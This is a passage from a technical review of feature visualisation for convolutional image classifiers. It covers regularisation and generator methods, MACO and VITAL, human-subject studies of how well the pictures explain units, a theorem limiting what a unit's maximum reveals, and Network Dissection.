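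### Decay, blur and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues dealt with these problems by modifying the image after each step instead of subtracting a penalty. They used four operations:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below one, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Blurring removes fine detail.
- Clipping by size sets the faintest pixels to zero.
- Clipping by contribution sets pixels to zero if they hardly affect the activation. To estimate the effect, it multiplies each pixel by its gradient, as some heat-map methods do.

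Zero here means the average colour of the training images at that pixel, so clipping leaves a neutral background. Without clipping, the background pixels all shift slightly and form a pattern, because almost every pixel affects the activation.

Each operation has at least one setting, and the settings interact. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations, looked at the pictures and chose four combinations that complemented one another. The table shows these four combinations and the pictures they produced for the class "gorilla".

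| Decay per step | Blur | Clipping | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Width 0.5, every 4 steps | Faintest 50% of pixels | A few important regions |
| 30% | None | Faintest 20% of pixels | Fine detail |
| 0.01% | Width 1, every 4 steps | None | Broad, smooth shapes |
| None | Width 0.5, every 4 steps | 90% of pixels with the smallest contribution | Mostly blank apart from the most influential pixels |

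Yosinski and colleagues thought the third combination was the best single choice and used it for most of their published pictures, but they advised looking at all four. This is sound advice, because a reader who saw only the third might conclude that the gorilla unit responds mainly to a dark, rounded mass, or, from the second alone, that it responds to hair. The blank background in the first and fourth is partly a product of the settings. The clipped pixels mattered less than the others but may still have had some effect.

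People chose these settings because the pictures looked good, and this is still the usual practice. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also ran a random search and kept the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They report no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so tuning by eye selects for something that the activation does not measure.

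### Shifting the image and changing the coordinates

Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. A gentler approach is to move the image slightly before every step. If the noise is a pattern of alternating dark and bright columns of pixels, a shift of one pixel swaps the dark columns with the bright ones, so a change that raises the activation at one step will tend to lower it at the next. An eye or a wheel looks much the same after this shift, so it continues to develop. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, and at each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The resulting pictures favour patterns that still activate the unit after such movements, and may understate a unit's sensitivity to very fine texture or exact position.

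Olah and colleagues also had the computer adjust an image's component waves instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of different widths, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and a Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. They scaled the waves so that an equal step in each produced the mixture found in photographs, where broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. They treated the colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together.

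In the two-pixel example, let u control the coarse part of the image and v the fine part, with a = 2u + v and b = 2u − v, so that u moves the pixels twice as far as v does. The activation 3a + 4b becomes 14u − v. From a black image, a step of 0.1 times the gradient gives u = 1.4 and v = −0.1, which is the image (2.7, 2.9). The same step taken directly in the pixels gives (0.3, 0.4). After one step, the new coordinates therefore give an image that is brighter and, relative to its brightness, smoother. But with the penalty 0.5(a² + b²), the best image is still (3, 4), because changing the coordinates does not change f or R.

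In this example the coordinates affect only the route. But a real unit's activation has many separate peaks, and the route can determine which one the computer reaches. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their coordinates only speed up the process or also act as a regulariser. Ordinary gradient ascent was still improving after very many steps, which suggests that it is just slow. But the new coordinates reduced the fine noise even with every regulariser switched off.

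### Image generators

The regularisers described so far rely on simple assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels are similar. Nguyen and colleagues replaced them with a second network that had learned what photographs look like. This generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. It was trained to produce images that match the photograph the code came from, cause similar activations in a classifier, and can't be told apart from real photographs by another network.

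To visualise a unit, the computer adjusts the code y to maximise f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, keeping both networks fixed. Here G(y) is the image that the generator makes from y, and f is the unit's activation. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within the range typical of real photographs. The method can find only images that the generator can produce. The results had natural colours and often showed one complete object, such as a table lamp, whereas earlier methods had scattered fragments of the object across the picture.

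This matters when judging whether networks learn the overall shapes of objects. Scattered fragments of bell pepper could mean that the network recognises peppers only by their shiny green skin. They could also result from optimising individual pixels, since it is easier to add another patch of skin than to coordinate a whole pepper. Yosinski and colleagues had already found beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels in pictures made with only simple regularisers. The generator's pictures of whole lamps also suggest that networks learn overall shapes, provided that the shape comes from the classifier and not from the generator.

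Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three classifiers on 2,000 classes each. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered copies. For one classifier they cut each copy into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the copies. They used the same generator for all three, and although it had never learned to draw such images, its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and blurred detail. The generator was therefore flexible enough to reveal large differences in what the classifiers had learned.

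The test is less informative about details that the generator tends to add anyway. For example, the generator learned from ImageNet photographs, where mowers commonly stand on grass, so it may have put grass around the lawn mower whether or not the classifier uses it. The test can't distinguish these possibilities. Olah and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which stronger regularisers give more realistic pictures but can also bring back the misleading correlations that synthesis was meant to avoid. At the extreme, the method becomes a search through real photographs.

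The generator was also less versatile than hoped. It was trained on the activations of a close relative of AlexNet, and it made its best pictures for networks of that design. Its pictures were worse for InceptionV1 and worse still for ResNet-50, whose design differs more from AlexNet's. Even for AlexNet-style networks, it drew the faces of people and animals poorly.

### Several pictures of one unit

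A single picture shows one peak of a unit's response, and a unit may have several. Starting again from different noise often produces a similar picture. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 whose ordinary feature visualisation shows eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they synthesised four pictures at once and rewarded them for being different, some contained no eyes and one had upward curves. All four had a furry texture, so the researchers concluded that the unit responds mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

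The reward is known as a diversity term. For each picture, the computer first calculates how strongly every pair of units k and l in the layer respond in the same places:

G(k, l) = Σ A_k(p) A_l(p), summed over all positions p,

where A_k(p) is the activation of unit k at position p. The numbers G(k, l) describe the texture and style of a picture without recording where anything is, so moving an object to another corner does not count as a difference. The diversity term is minus the cosine similarity of these numbers, added up over every pair of pictures. The computer maximises it together with the activation.

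For another unit, the diversity term produced several kinds of ball. But the term can also introduce features the unit does not need, such as stray eyes, and the pictures may differ in ways a person would not choose. Someone studying the ball unit might want one picture of a football and another of a golf ball, which the term does not guarantee. Researchers must also choose how different the pictures should be and how to measure the difference, which adds settings to tune.

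One alternative is to group the photographs that activate a unit and start from the average image of each group. Another is to activate two units at once. Maximising "bird" and "apron" together gives a different bird from maximising "bird" and "candles".

Sometimes the class itself is varied. The generator of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues often drew patches of fur for dog classes and parts of a bus for "school bus". They found that only 2% of the school bus photographs showed the whole vehicle in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. When they moved the standard views into a separate class and retrained the classifier, the generator drew a complete bus with wheels and windows for the new class. The earlier fragments probably showed accurately what the unit had learned.

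Photographs can also give an incomplete view. Yosinski and colleagues studied a unit for which the nine photographs that activated it most strongly were of dog faces. It also responded to flowers on a blanket, and the synthesised pictures partly showed this. Another unit, in InceptionV1, yielded pictures of cats, foxes and cars, which are hard to group under one theme.

### Matching real photographs instead of maximising

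Researchers still used the 2017 recipe in 2025. *Probing the Probes* combines gradient ascent with random rotation, scaling and cropping to visualise concepts that a layer's units represent jointly, such as "boat" or "cat". *SALVE* uses decay, a smoothness penalty and random transformations to visualise features that a sparse autoencoder has extracted. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features from a large set.

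Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced a newer alternative, MACO, in 2023. Each wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and adjusts only the phases. This keeps the total amount of fine detail constant, so the picture cannot fill up with fine noise, but it also cannot show that a unit responds best to an unusual amount of fine detail. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to make one picture for several units by maximising the sum of their activations.

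*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with matching to 50 reference images. These are random photographs of a class or, for an internal unit, the patches that activate it most. The method adjusts the synthesised image until the activations inside the network have the same distribution as they do for the reference images. Suppose a unit's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 in the synthesised image and, in order of size, 0, 2 and 4 in the reference images. Pairing the activations by rank gives the targets 4, 0 and 2. Each activation is off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. If the image repeated a motif everywhere and produced 5, 5 and 5, the error would be almost 12, so the method discourages this wallpaper effect.

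Görgün and colleagues made pictures of ImageNet classes with several methods and checked whether the network under study assigned them to the right class. They also gave the pictures to CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text descriptions. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the network and CLIP each recognised, with ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt as the networks under study. DeepInversion is another method that uses the statistics of a network's activations.

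| Pictures | ResNet-50 itself | CLIP, on ResNet-50's pictures | ConvNeXt itself | CLIP, on ConvNeXt's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates (2017) | 21.3 | 6.7 | 60.1 | 2.8 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 66.1 | 7.2 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.97 | 63.5 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.7 |

The low figures for the two maximising methods are surprising, because those methods raised the score of the class that the network then failed to choose. They may have raised other scores as well, as with the hartebeest and the impala. ResNet-50 classified MACO's picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. Tuning the resolution for human viewers also made the pictures harder for the network to recognise. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures easier to read at a resolution of 1,024 pixels than at 224, but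 ResNet-50 recognised only 2.1% of the larger ones.

Görgün and colleagues compared synthesised pictures for 90 internal units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A MACO picture activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these photographs about 26% of the time, a Fourier picture 31% and a VITAL picture 56%. In these tests, MACO and Fourier, the methods that maximise activation, usually produced weaker stimuli than the photographs.

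VITAL's high recognition rates should be interpreted with care, because a method that imitates the activations of pineapple photographs ought to produce something that looks like a pineapple, even if the network recognises pineapples by a small part of them. Features that occur together are again a problem, since grass will appear in the reference images for a unit that responds to birds' beaks. For internal units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. When they tried this on the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the picture shrank to little more than the cap. They describe a trade-off between making a picture easy to understand and making it faithful to the network's reasoning. Their main comparison does not use relevance weights for the pictures of classes.

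Fifty-eight participants rated VITAL's pictures above those of its rivals, but the ratings don't measure whether such pictures help people predict what a unit does. VITAL still has trouble with complicated scenes and sometimes gets the structure of an object wrong, as with a Persian cat. It takes about 40 seconds per class and two to three minutes per internal unit, while MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds per class.

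### Other networks

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used Fourier coordinates and random transformations to make pictures for three convolutional networks and a transformer. The pictures for "ladybug" had red and black spots in all four networks. Those from MobileNet, the smallest, showed clusters of repeated insects, those from InceptionV3 showed more coherent scenes, and those from the transformer were diffuse, without clear outlines. Inside MobileNet, the pictures progressed from edges through honeycombs and grids to fur and eyes, which agrees with what other methods find. Zhu and Cangelosi interpret the contrasts between networks as differences in how the networks represent objects, but the evidence for this is weaker. The optimisation ran for the same 1,000 steps on each network, and a method that suits one design may work badly for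 another, as happened with the generator.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended the method to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise in many stages. They compared ordinary units in one layer with features from a sparse autoencoder. Most of the ordinary units gave unclear pictures. The picture for one unit mixed eyes, paws and feathers, although the unit's activation reached 14.3, far above its normal range of 3 to 5. Many of the autoencoder's features gave recognisable pictures, such as roses or human figures. The picture for one feature showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The photographs and paintings that activated this feature shared that diagonal but had no object in common, so the diagonal would have been easy to miss without the synthesised picture.

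Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference in clarity to the autoencoder, but they also tuned the two versions separately, by eye. For the ordinary units, they used a smoothness penalty and smoothed gradients. For the autoencoder's features, they used neither, but added a different penalty that kept the average and spread of the values normal. Every optimisation started from an image that Stable Diffusion had generated while they artificially boosted the unit or feature, and the boost was ten times as strong for the autoencoder's features. Without such a starting image, both versions produced only noise. One autoencoder feature gave a muddy texture until stronger random transformations and the new penalty turned it into a clear picture of cables. Images that activated the feature also contained cable-like structures, which is a reason to trust the tuned picture over the muddy one.

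## How far can a synthesised picture be trusted?

The picture of cables looked clearer after tuning, but a clear picture is only useful if it helps someone predict how the unit will respond to other images. One can test this by showing people pictures of a unit's preferred input and asking them about its activations. Researchers in Tübingen ran two such experiments on InceptionV1, using pictures made by the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. Some of them later joined researchers elsewhere to compare how the network processes such pictures and photographs, and to work out mathematically what one can infer from a unit's maximum about its other responses.

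### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two photographs activates a unit more. The photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's responses to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so the difference was always large. Next to them, participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These examples were synthesised in some trials and photographs in others, and a control condition had no examples. The researchers measured each unit's response before its ReLU, so the weakest responses are negative, and one can synthesise pictures for that extreme too by minimising the response instead of maximising it.

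Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. Of these, 36 were chosen at random from all nine of the network's main blocks, and the researchers picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with synthesised examples and 92 ± 2% with photographs (± two standard errors). With photographs they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without examples they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the answer, and half of those guesses were right, then they recognised it in 64% of trials with synthesised examples and 84% with photographs.

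Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped people more than the synthesised pictures did. A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, gave the same ranking and found no significant difference between laypeople and experts. Photographs led to 91% correct answers and synthesised pictures to 72%, down from 82% in the first experiment. The mix of units and people had changed, so the method does not have a fixed score. When participants saw just one strongly activating example, the scores fell to 65% for a synthesised picture and 73% for a photograph. Publications often print a single picture per unit, so their readers are in roughly this position.

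The published pictures were not much better than the rest. Participants did only slightly better on the nine hand-picked units than on the random ones, with both kinds of example. Their ratings of how intuitive the synthesised pictures were as explanations of the photographs varied widely and were neutral on average.

Some of the failures probably come from the settings used to synthesise the pictures. One unit in an early layer seemed to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The photographs showed this clearly, but the direction of the lines looked random in the synthesised pictures. Borowski and colleagues suspect two causes: the diversity term, which rewards pictures for differing from one another, and their use of the same settings for every layer. Other failures were specific to the unit. For one unit in a middle layer, only four of the ten participants answered correctly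 with synthesised pictures, compared with nine with photographs. For a unit in the last block, it was the other way round.

The synthesised pictures also pushed the units well outside their normal range, to activations almost always about ten times those produced by the most strongly activating photographs. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs, the pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. In InceptionV1, the recognisable shapes in a feature visualisation therefore develop mostly at activations that no photograph in the collection produces.

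### Covering part of one photograph

A participant choosing between two photographs can use any cue that tends to accompany the right answer. If a unit detects lawn mowers, a participant who wrongly believes that it detects grass will still usually pick the photograph with the mower. Photographs contain many such cues, whereas synthesised images are supposed to isolate what causes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this advantage should matter. They reasoned that a person who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how the response changes when that cause is removed.

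The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. A computer had tried every position for the square and chosen the two that left the activation lowest and highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Both copies show the same scene, so knowing that the unit responds to outdoor pictures doesn't help. If the photograph shows a mower on grass, for example, participants need to know which of the two the unit responds to.

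Of 323 people recruited online, the analysis includes 250 who passed attention checks, 50 in each of five conditions. Each completed 18 main trials. Depending on the condition, they saw nine synthesised pictures, nine photographs, a mixture of four synthesised pictures and five photographs, nine photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or no examples. The table compares the results with those of the earlier task.

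| Examples shown | Which photograph activates the unit more? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthesised pictures | 82 ± 4% | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs | 92 ± 2% | 66–67% |
| Mixture, or blurred photographs | – | 66–67% |

The summary of the work gives the figure as 68%, but the detailed results give 67%. All four kinds of example helped a little, with no significant difference between them. The two lead researchers also took the test under every condition. Although they had designed it, they scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

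Participants who saw no examples scored well above 50% because they could partly guess the answer from the photograph, where the part that affects a unit most often belongs to the main object. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored about 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. Feature visualisations therefore raised scores about eight points above what people achieved from the photograph alone, and about five points above what these crude rules achieved.

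Participants' accuracy varied widely between units. They did very well on a few, such as one that apparently responded to yellow and black, but scored below chance on another. They also did better when the two covered copies differed more in activation. Participants who had seen synthesised pictures agreed with each other less than those who had seen photographs, which suggests that the synthesised pictures left more room for interpretation.

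### What a defender can answer

Both experiments ask questions about photographs, which arguably favours photographs as examples. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. This is a fair reply for someone who wants to know how a classifier will behave in use, but less convincing for someone who uses synthesis to find out which of several features that always occur together a unit depends on. The covering task is closer to that second purpose, and there the synthesised pictures no longer did worse than the photographs. They may be better at separating features but lose that advantage because they look strange. However, the scores are so close that the task may be too hard to show any difference.

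The test may be insensitive. The square covers about a sixth of a 224 by 224 pixel image, the size InceptionV1 takes, so it can hide a whole head when the unit responds only to the eyes. If the feature appears in several places, as fur does, covering one of them changes little. In such trials, even a participant with the right idea about the unit may have to guess. Nobody has measured how well people would do with an accurate verbal description of each unit, so it is hard to say how far 68% is below the best possible score.

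A defender can also point out that both experiments used one method with its standard settings. Newer methods might do better, and Zimmermann and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of example so that others could add new methods without repeating the old trials. A defender can add that Olah and colleagues never meant the pictures to stand alone and recommended looking at photographs as well. The mixed condition tested this combination, and it did no better than either kind of example on its own.

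The experiments support a modest view of the method. Synthesised pictures contain enough information about units to raise people's accuracy from chance to about 80% on an easy question. But searching through existing photographs takes less work, and was as informative in one task and clearly more informative in the other.

### Does the network process the pictures as it does photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations are misleading, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered InceptionV1.

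Their test starts from the idea that images of the same class have features in common. Photographs of cats tend to show paws and fur, so they should activate many of the same units on the way to the "cat" score. A good feature visualisation for "cat" should activate those units too. The researchers used the class units at the end of the network because, unlike with internal units, one knows what these are supposed to respond to. For each layer, the procedure is as follows:

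1. Run two images through the network and list the layer's activations for each, in the same order.
2. Replace each activation by its rank within its own list, and correlate the two sets of ranks. This is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
3. Repeat this for many pairs of photographs from the same class and call the average s. Do the same for photographs from different classes, which gives d, and for visualisations paired with photographs of the same class, which gives v.
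4. Calculate (v − d) / (s − d).

The result is 1 if the network processes a visualisation as much like a photograph of its class as it does another such photograph. It is 0 if the visualisation has no more in common with those photographs than a picture of something else would. For example, if s is 0.40, d is 0.30 and v is 0.31, the result is 0.1. Because the comparison uses ranks, the very large activations that synthesised pictures cause do not lower the result by themselves. Activations of 5, 1 and 3, for instance, have the same ranks as 90, 10 and 40.

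InceptionV1 has 138 layers, counting the parts of each block, and the largest has 802,816 activations. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of images would take about 1,800 years, so they drew ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared only a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the result was close to 0. By these activations, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its edges and colours, but argue that it should match them in the middle and upper layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units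 for parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The mismatch might arise only because the pictures are unlike anything in the training data. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which has no classes in common with ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still activated the network far more similarly than visualisations and photographs did. Coming from outside the training data is therefore not enough to explain the mismatch, though the researchers say that visualisations may be much further from the training photographs than either collection is.

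This is strong evidence that the pictures activate the class units by an unusual route, but it is less clear that a faithful picture should score 1. The correlation counts every activation in a layer equally, including those for the background. Photographs of one class often share a background, such as water behind boats, which raises s. A picture that isolated the boat, as its makers intended, would score lower because it lacked the water. Even so, the boat itself should produce some similarity in the middle layers, so the missing background explains a low score more easily than a score near 0. The result also covers only ten class units in one network. A picture for a unit halfway up has fewer layers to pass through, so it may not follow an equally unusual route.

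A feature visualisation does activate its unit, as anyone can confirm by running it through the network. But the comparison casts doubt on the assumption that photographs activate the unit for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different routes through the network may explain why photographs were more helpful to people in the earlier experiments. This is plausible, but those experiments tested internal units, while the comparison tested class units.

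One possible remedy is to start the optimisation from a real image instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this to show what in that image a unit responds to. It reports that the resulting images resemble both the original photograph and the target feature, and that the model processes them "along a natural circuit". Much of that naturalness may come from the photograph. The method also explains only a unit's response to one particular image, not what the unit responds to in general.

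VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, should also do well on the comparison, because it matches activations in about five layers to those of photographs. But the comparison is then a less independent test, because VITAL already optimises for something similar to what is being measured. A high score is still not guaranteed, since VITAL ignores where in a feature map an activation occurs, whereas the correlation compares activations position by position.

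### From a maximum to the rest of the function

A unit's activation is a function of the image, and a feature visualisation shows, at best, where that function has its maximum. This generally reveals little about the function's values elsewhere, so better pictures would not remove the problem underlying these experiments.

Two functions of a single number illustrate this. Both are 0 at input 0 and reach their maximum of 100 at input 10, with straight lines between the values in the table.

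| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| g | 0 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

A perfect visualisation of either function would show the input 10, and a perfect picture of the opposite extreme would show 0. Yet f is higher at 2 than at 1, and g is higher at 1 than at 2. Someone who had only the visualisations and had to say which of these two inputs gives the higher activation, as in the experiment with two photographs, could do no better than guess. Small networks can compute both functions. For inputs from 0 to 10,

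f(x) = 20x + 20 ReLU(x − 1) − 35 ReLU(x − 2)

g(x) = 60x − 100 ReLU(x − 1) + 50 ReLU(x − 2).

Geirhos and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. It assumes that every pixel value and every activation lies between fixed limits, and that the observer knows exactly which images activate the unit most and least and what those two activations are. The second assumption is generous to the observer, since gradient ascent may well stop at a lower peak. The observer may use any rule to turn this knowledge into predictions for other images.

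Without seeing any pictures, an observer can always predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation and never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same two activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. A companion theorem shows that the observer cannot be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The only exceptions are units that always give the same activation.

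Both theorems hold if the observer knows nothing about the function. They still hold if the observer knows that it is a neural network, that it is piecewise linear, like f and g, or that it never decreases as its inputs increase.

### Which assumptions would help?

Some stronger assumptions do narrow the possibilities. The next table keeps the minimum of 0 at input 0 and the maximum of 100 at input 10, and gives the values a function could still have at two other inputs.

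| What the observer also knows | Value at input 1 | Value at input 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| It never falls as the input rises | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| It changes by at most 20 per unit of input | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 |
| It changes by at most 12 per unit of input | 0 to 12 | 40 to 60 |
| It is convex (its slope never decreases) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 50 |
| It is a straight line | 10 | 50 |

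If we know that the function never falls, we can rule out g and conclude that the function is at least as high at 2 as at 1, though this doesn't help us predict its values. Choosing between two images is easier than predicting an activation, and a weaker assumption can be enough. This assumption is less useful with real images, because one photograph is seldom brighter than another at every pixel.

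Limits on how fast the function changes, called Lipschitz constants, are the most relevant to networks. With a limit of 20, the function can still take any value halfway between the extremes, while a limit of 12 leaves only a narrow band. Adversarial examples, in which a barely visible change to a photograph completely changes the output, show that the limit for ordinary networks is too high to help much.

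Even a unit that only multiplies and adds can be ambiguous once it has more than one input. Suppose one unit computes 3a + 4b from two pixels and another computes 4a + 3b, with both pixels limited to values between 0 and 1. Both units reach their maximum of 7 when both pixels are fully bright and their minimum of 0 when both are black. Their pictures are therefore identical, although the first unit responds more strongly to b alone and the second to a alone. A regulariser can remove this ambiguity. As in the earlier example with two pixels, a strong enough penalty on brightness makes each picture proportional to the unit's weights, so an observer who knows that the units are linear can tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction reliable for functions of this kind. It cannot do the same for units in the upper layers, which are far from linear.

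### Is the theorem too strict for trained networks?

The theorem is a worst-case result about both the unit and the image. It shows that the observer's rule fails for some other unit on some image. That image may be noise that no one would ever show to the network, and the unit may be one that training on photographs would never produce.

Geirhos and colleagues do have a version of their proof for networks that minimise their average error on training data, but its assumptions are weak. It covers any function that would minimise the error on some set of data, and the researchers can invent that data. The proof doesn't use anything InceptionV1 learned from photographs of dogs, cars and mushrooms. They reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions of the kind that training can easily produce, but concede that they cannot say how often it does so without a much better theory of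 what networks learn from realistic data.

The experiments with people suggest that the worst case is not typical. Most of the units in the experiment with two photographs were chosen at random, and synthesised pictures raised the score from about 50% to 82%. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the theorem, since an observer's way of reading pictures may happen to suit these units. For other possible units, the same way of reading would lead to scores below chance. But if such units were as common in InceptionV1 as those that suit observers, the average could not have risen so far above 50%. Training evidently tends to produce units that people can partly predict from their maxima.

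It is unknown how far this extends, because both photographs in each trial came from the extremes of the unit's responses. An observer can do well at that task without knowing how the unit responds to the images in between, which are the great majority. If the unit's tuning curve has a second, lower peak, a picture of the highest peak could badly mislead the observer about those images. Borowski and colleagues propose more closely matched pairs of photographs as a next step.

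The theorem doesn't justify replacing synthesised pictures with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues expect their result to extend to collections of strongly activating photographs, because two functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and still differ sharply nearby. If photographs work better in practice, it is for a reason the theorem doesn't cover, perhaps that they resemble the images about which people have to make predictions.

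People who use either kind of example seem to assume that images which look alike to them will activate a unit to a similar degree. This resembles a limit on how fast the unit's activation can change between images, with distance measured by appearance instead of pixel by pixel. Adversarial examples violate this assumption, though photographs of the same kind of object may mostly satisfy it. Whether it holds for a particular unit has to be measured, for instance with stimuli that vary one property at a time.

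Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that units closer to linear are easier to interpret. For each of 84 units in InceptionV1, they started gradient ascent from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. In a linear unit, the direction would not change. Units whose gradients turned less at the very beginning tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened when they included later steps, and the distance of the whole path from a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers rightly call the evidence preliminary.

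They advise using feature visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it, and combining them with other evidence. The pictures of the fur unit that Olah and colleagues described suggested the idea, but the photograph of the spoon was better evidence for it, because the photograph had not been used to make the pictures and might easily have failed to activate the unit.

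## Do individual units match concepts, and does the network depend on them?

The photograph of the spoon tested a description of one unit, but a large network has thousands. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must activate when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must change the role the concept plays in the prediction. Researchers have tested the first condition by comparing units with labelled images, and the second by switching units off.

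### Scoring a unit against labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels specify which pixels show the concept, while those for textures and scenes apply to the whole image. The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

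1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
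5. Compare this mask with the mask of each concept by calculating their intersection over union, or IoU.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The IoU is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a unit's mask covers 200 pixels, the mask for "dog" covers 300, and they share 100. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. A perfect match would score 1. The method adds up the shared pixels and the combined pixels over all the images before dividing, so a unit can't get a high score just because the masks happen to match in a few images.

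The cut-off of 0.04 is low. Two masks of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared only eight pixels, leaving 92% of the unit's mask outside the concept. Freiesleben objects that units often coactivate only weakly with the concepts they supposedly represent. However, a mask covering a random 0.5% of the pixels would score below 0.005 for any concept, so 0.04 is well above chance. Differences in mask size also limit the score, so a unit's mask that lies entirely inside a concept's mask ten times its size scores just 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank.

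### How many units match

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image regions that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Other people had already written descriptions of the units. The table draws on a longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). The table first gives the number of units with a description that raters accepted. For these units only, the last two columns show how often raters accepted the automatic label and the human description.

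| Layer | Units people could describe | Colours and textures | Objects | Automatic label accepted | Human description accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 | 109 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 | 127 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 | 114 | 71% | 91% |

Raters accepted the automatic label for about 138 of the 256 units (54%) in the fifth layer. They accepted it for only about 21 of 96 (22%) in the first layer, because Broden's colours and textures describe few of the simple patterns found there. Object units become more common towards the top, which agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw in their image patches.

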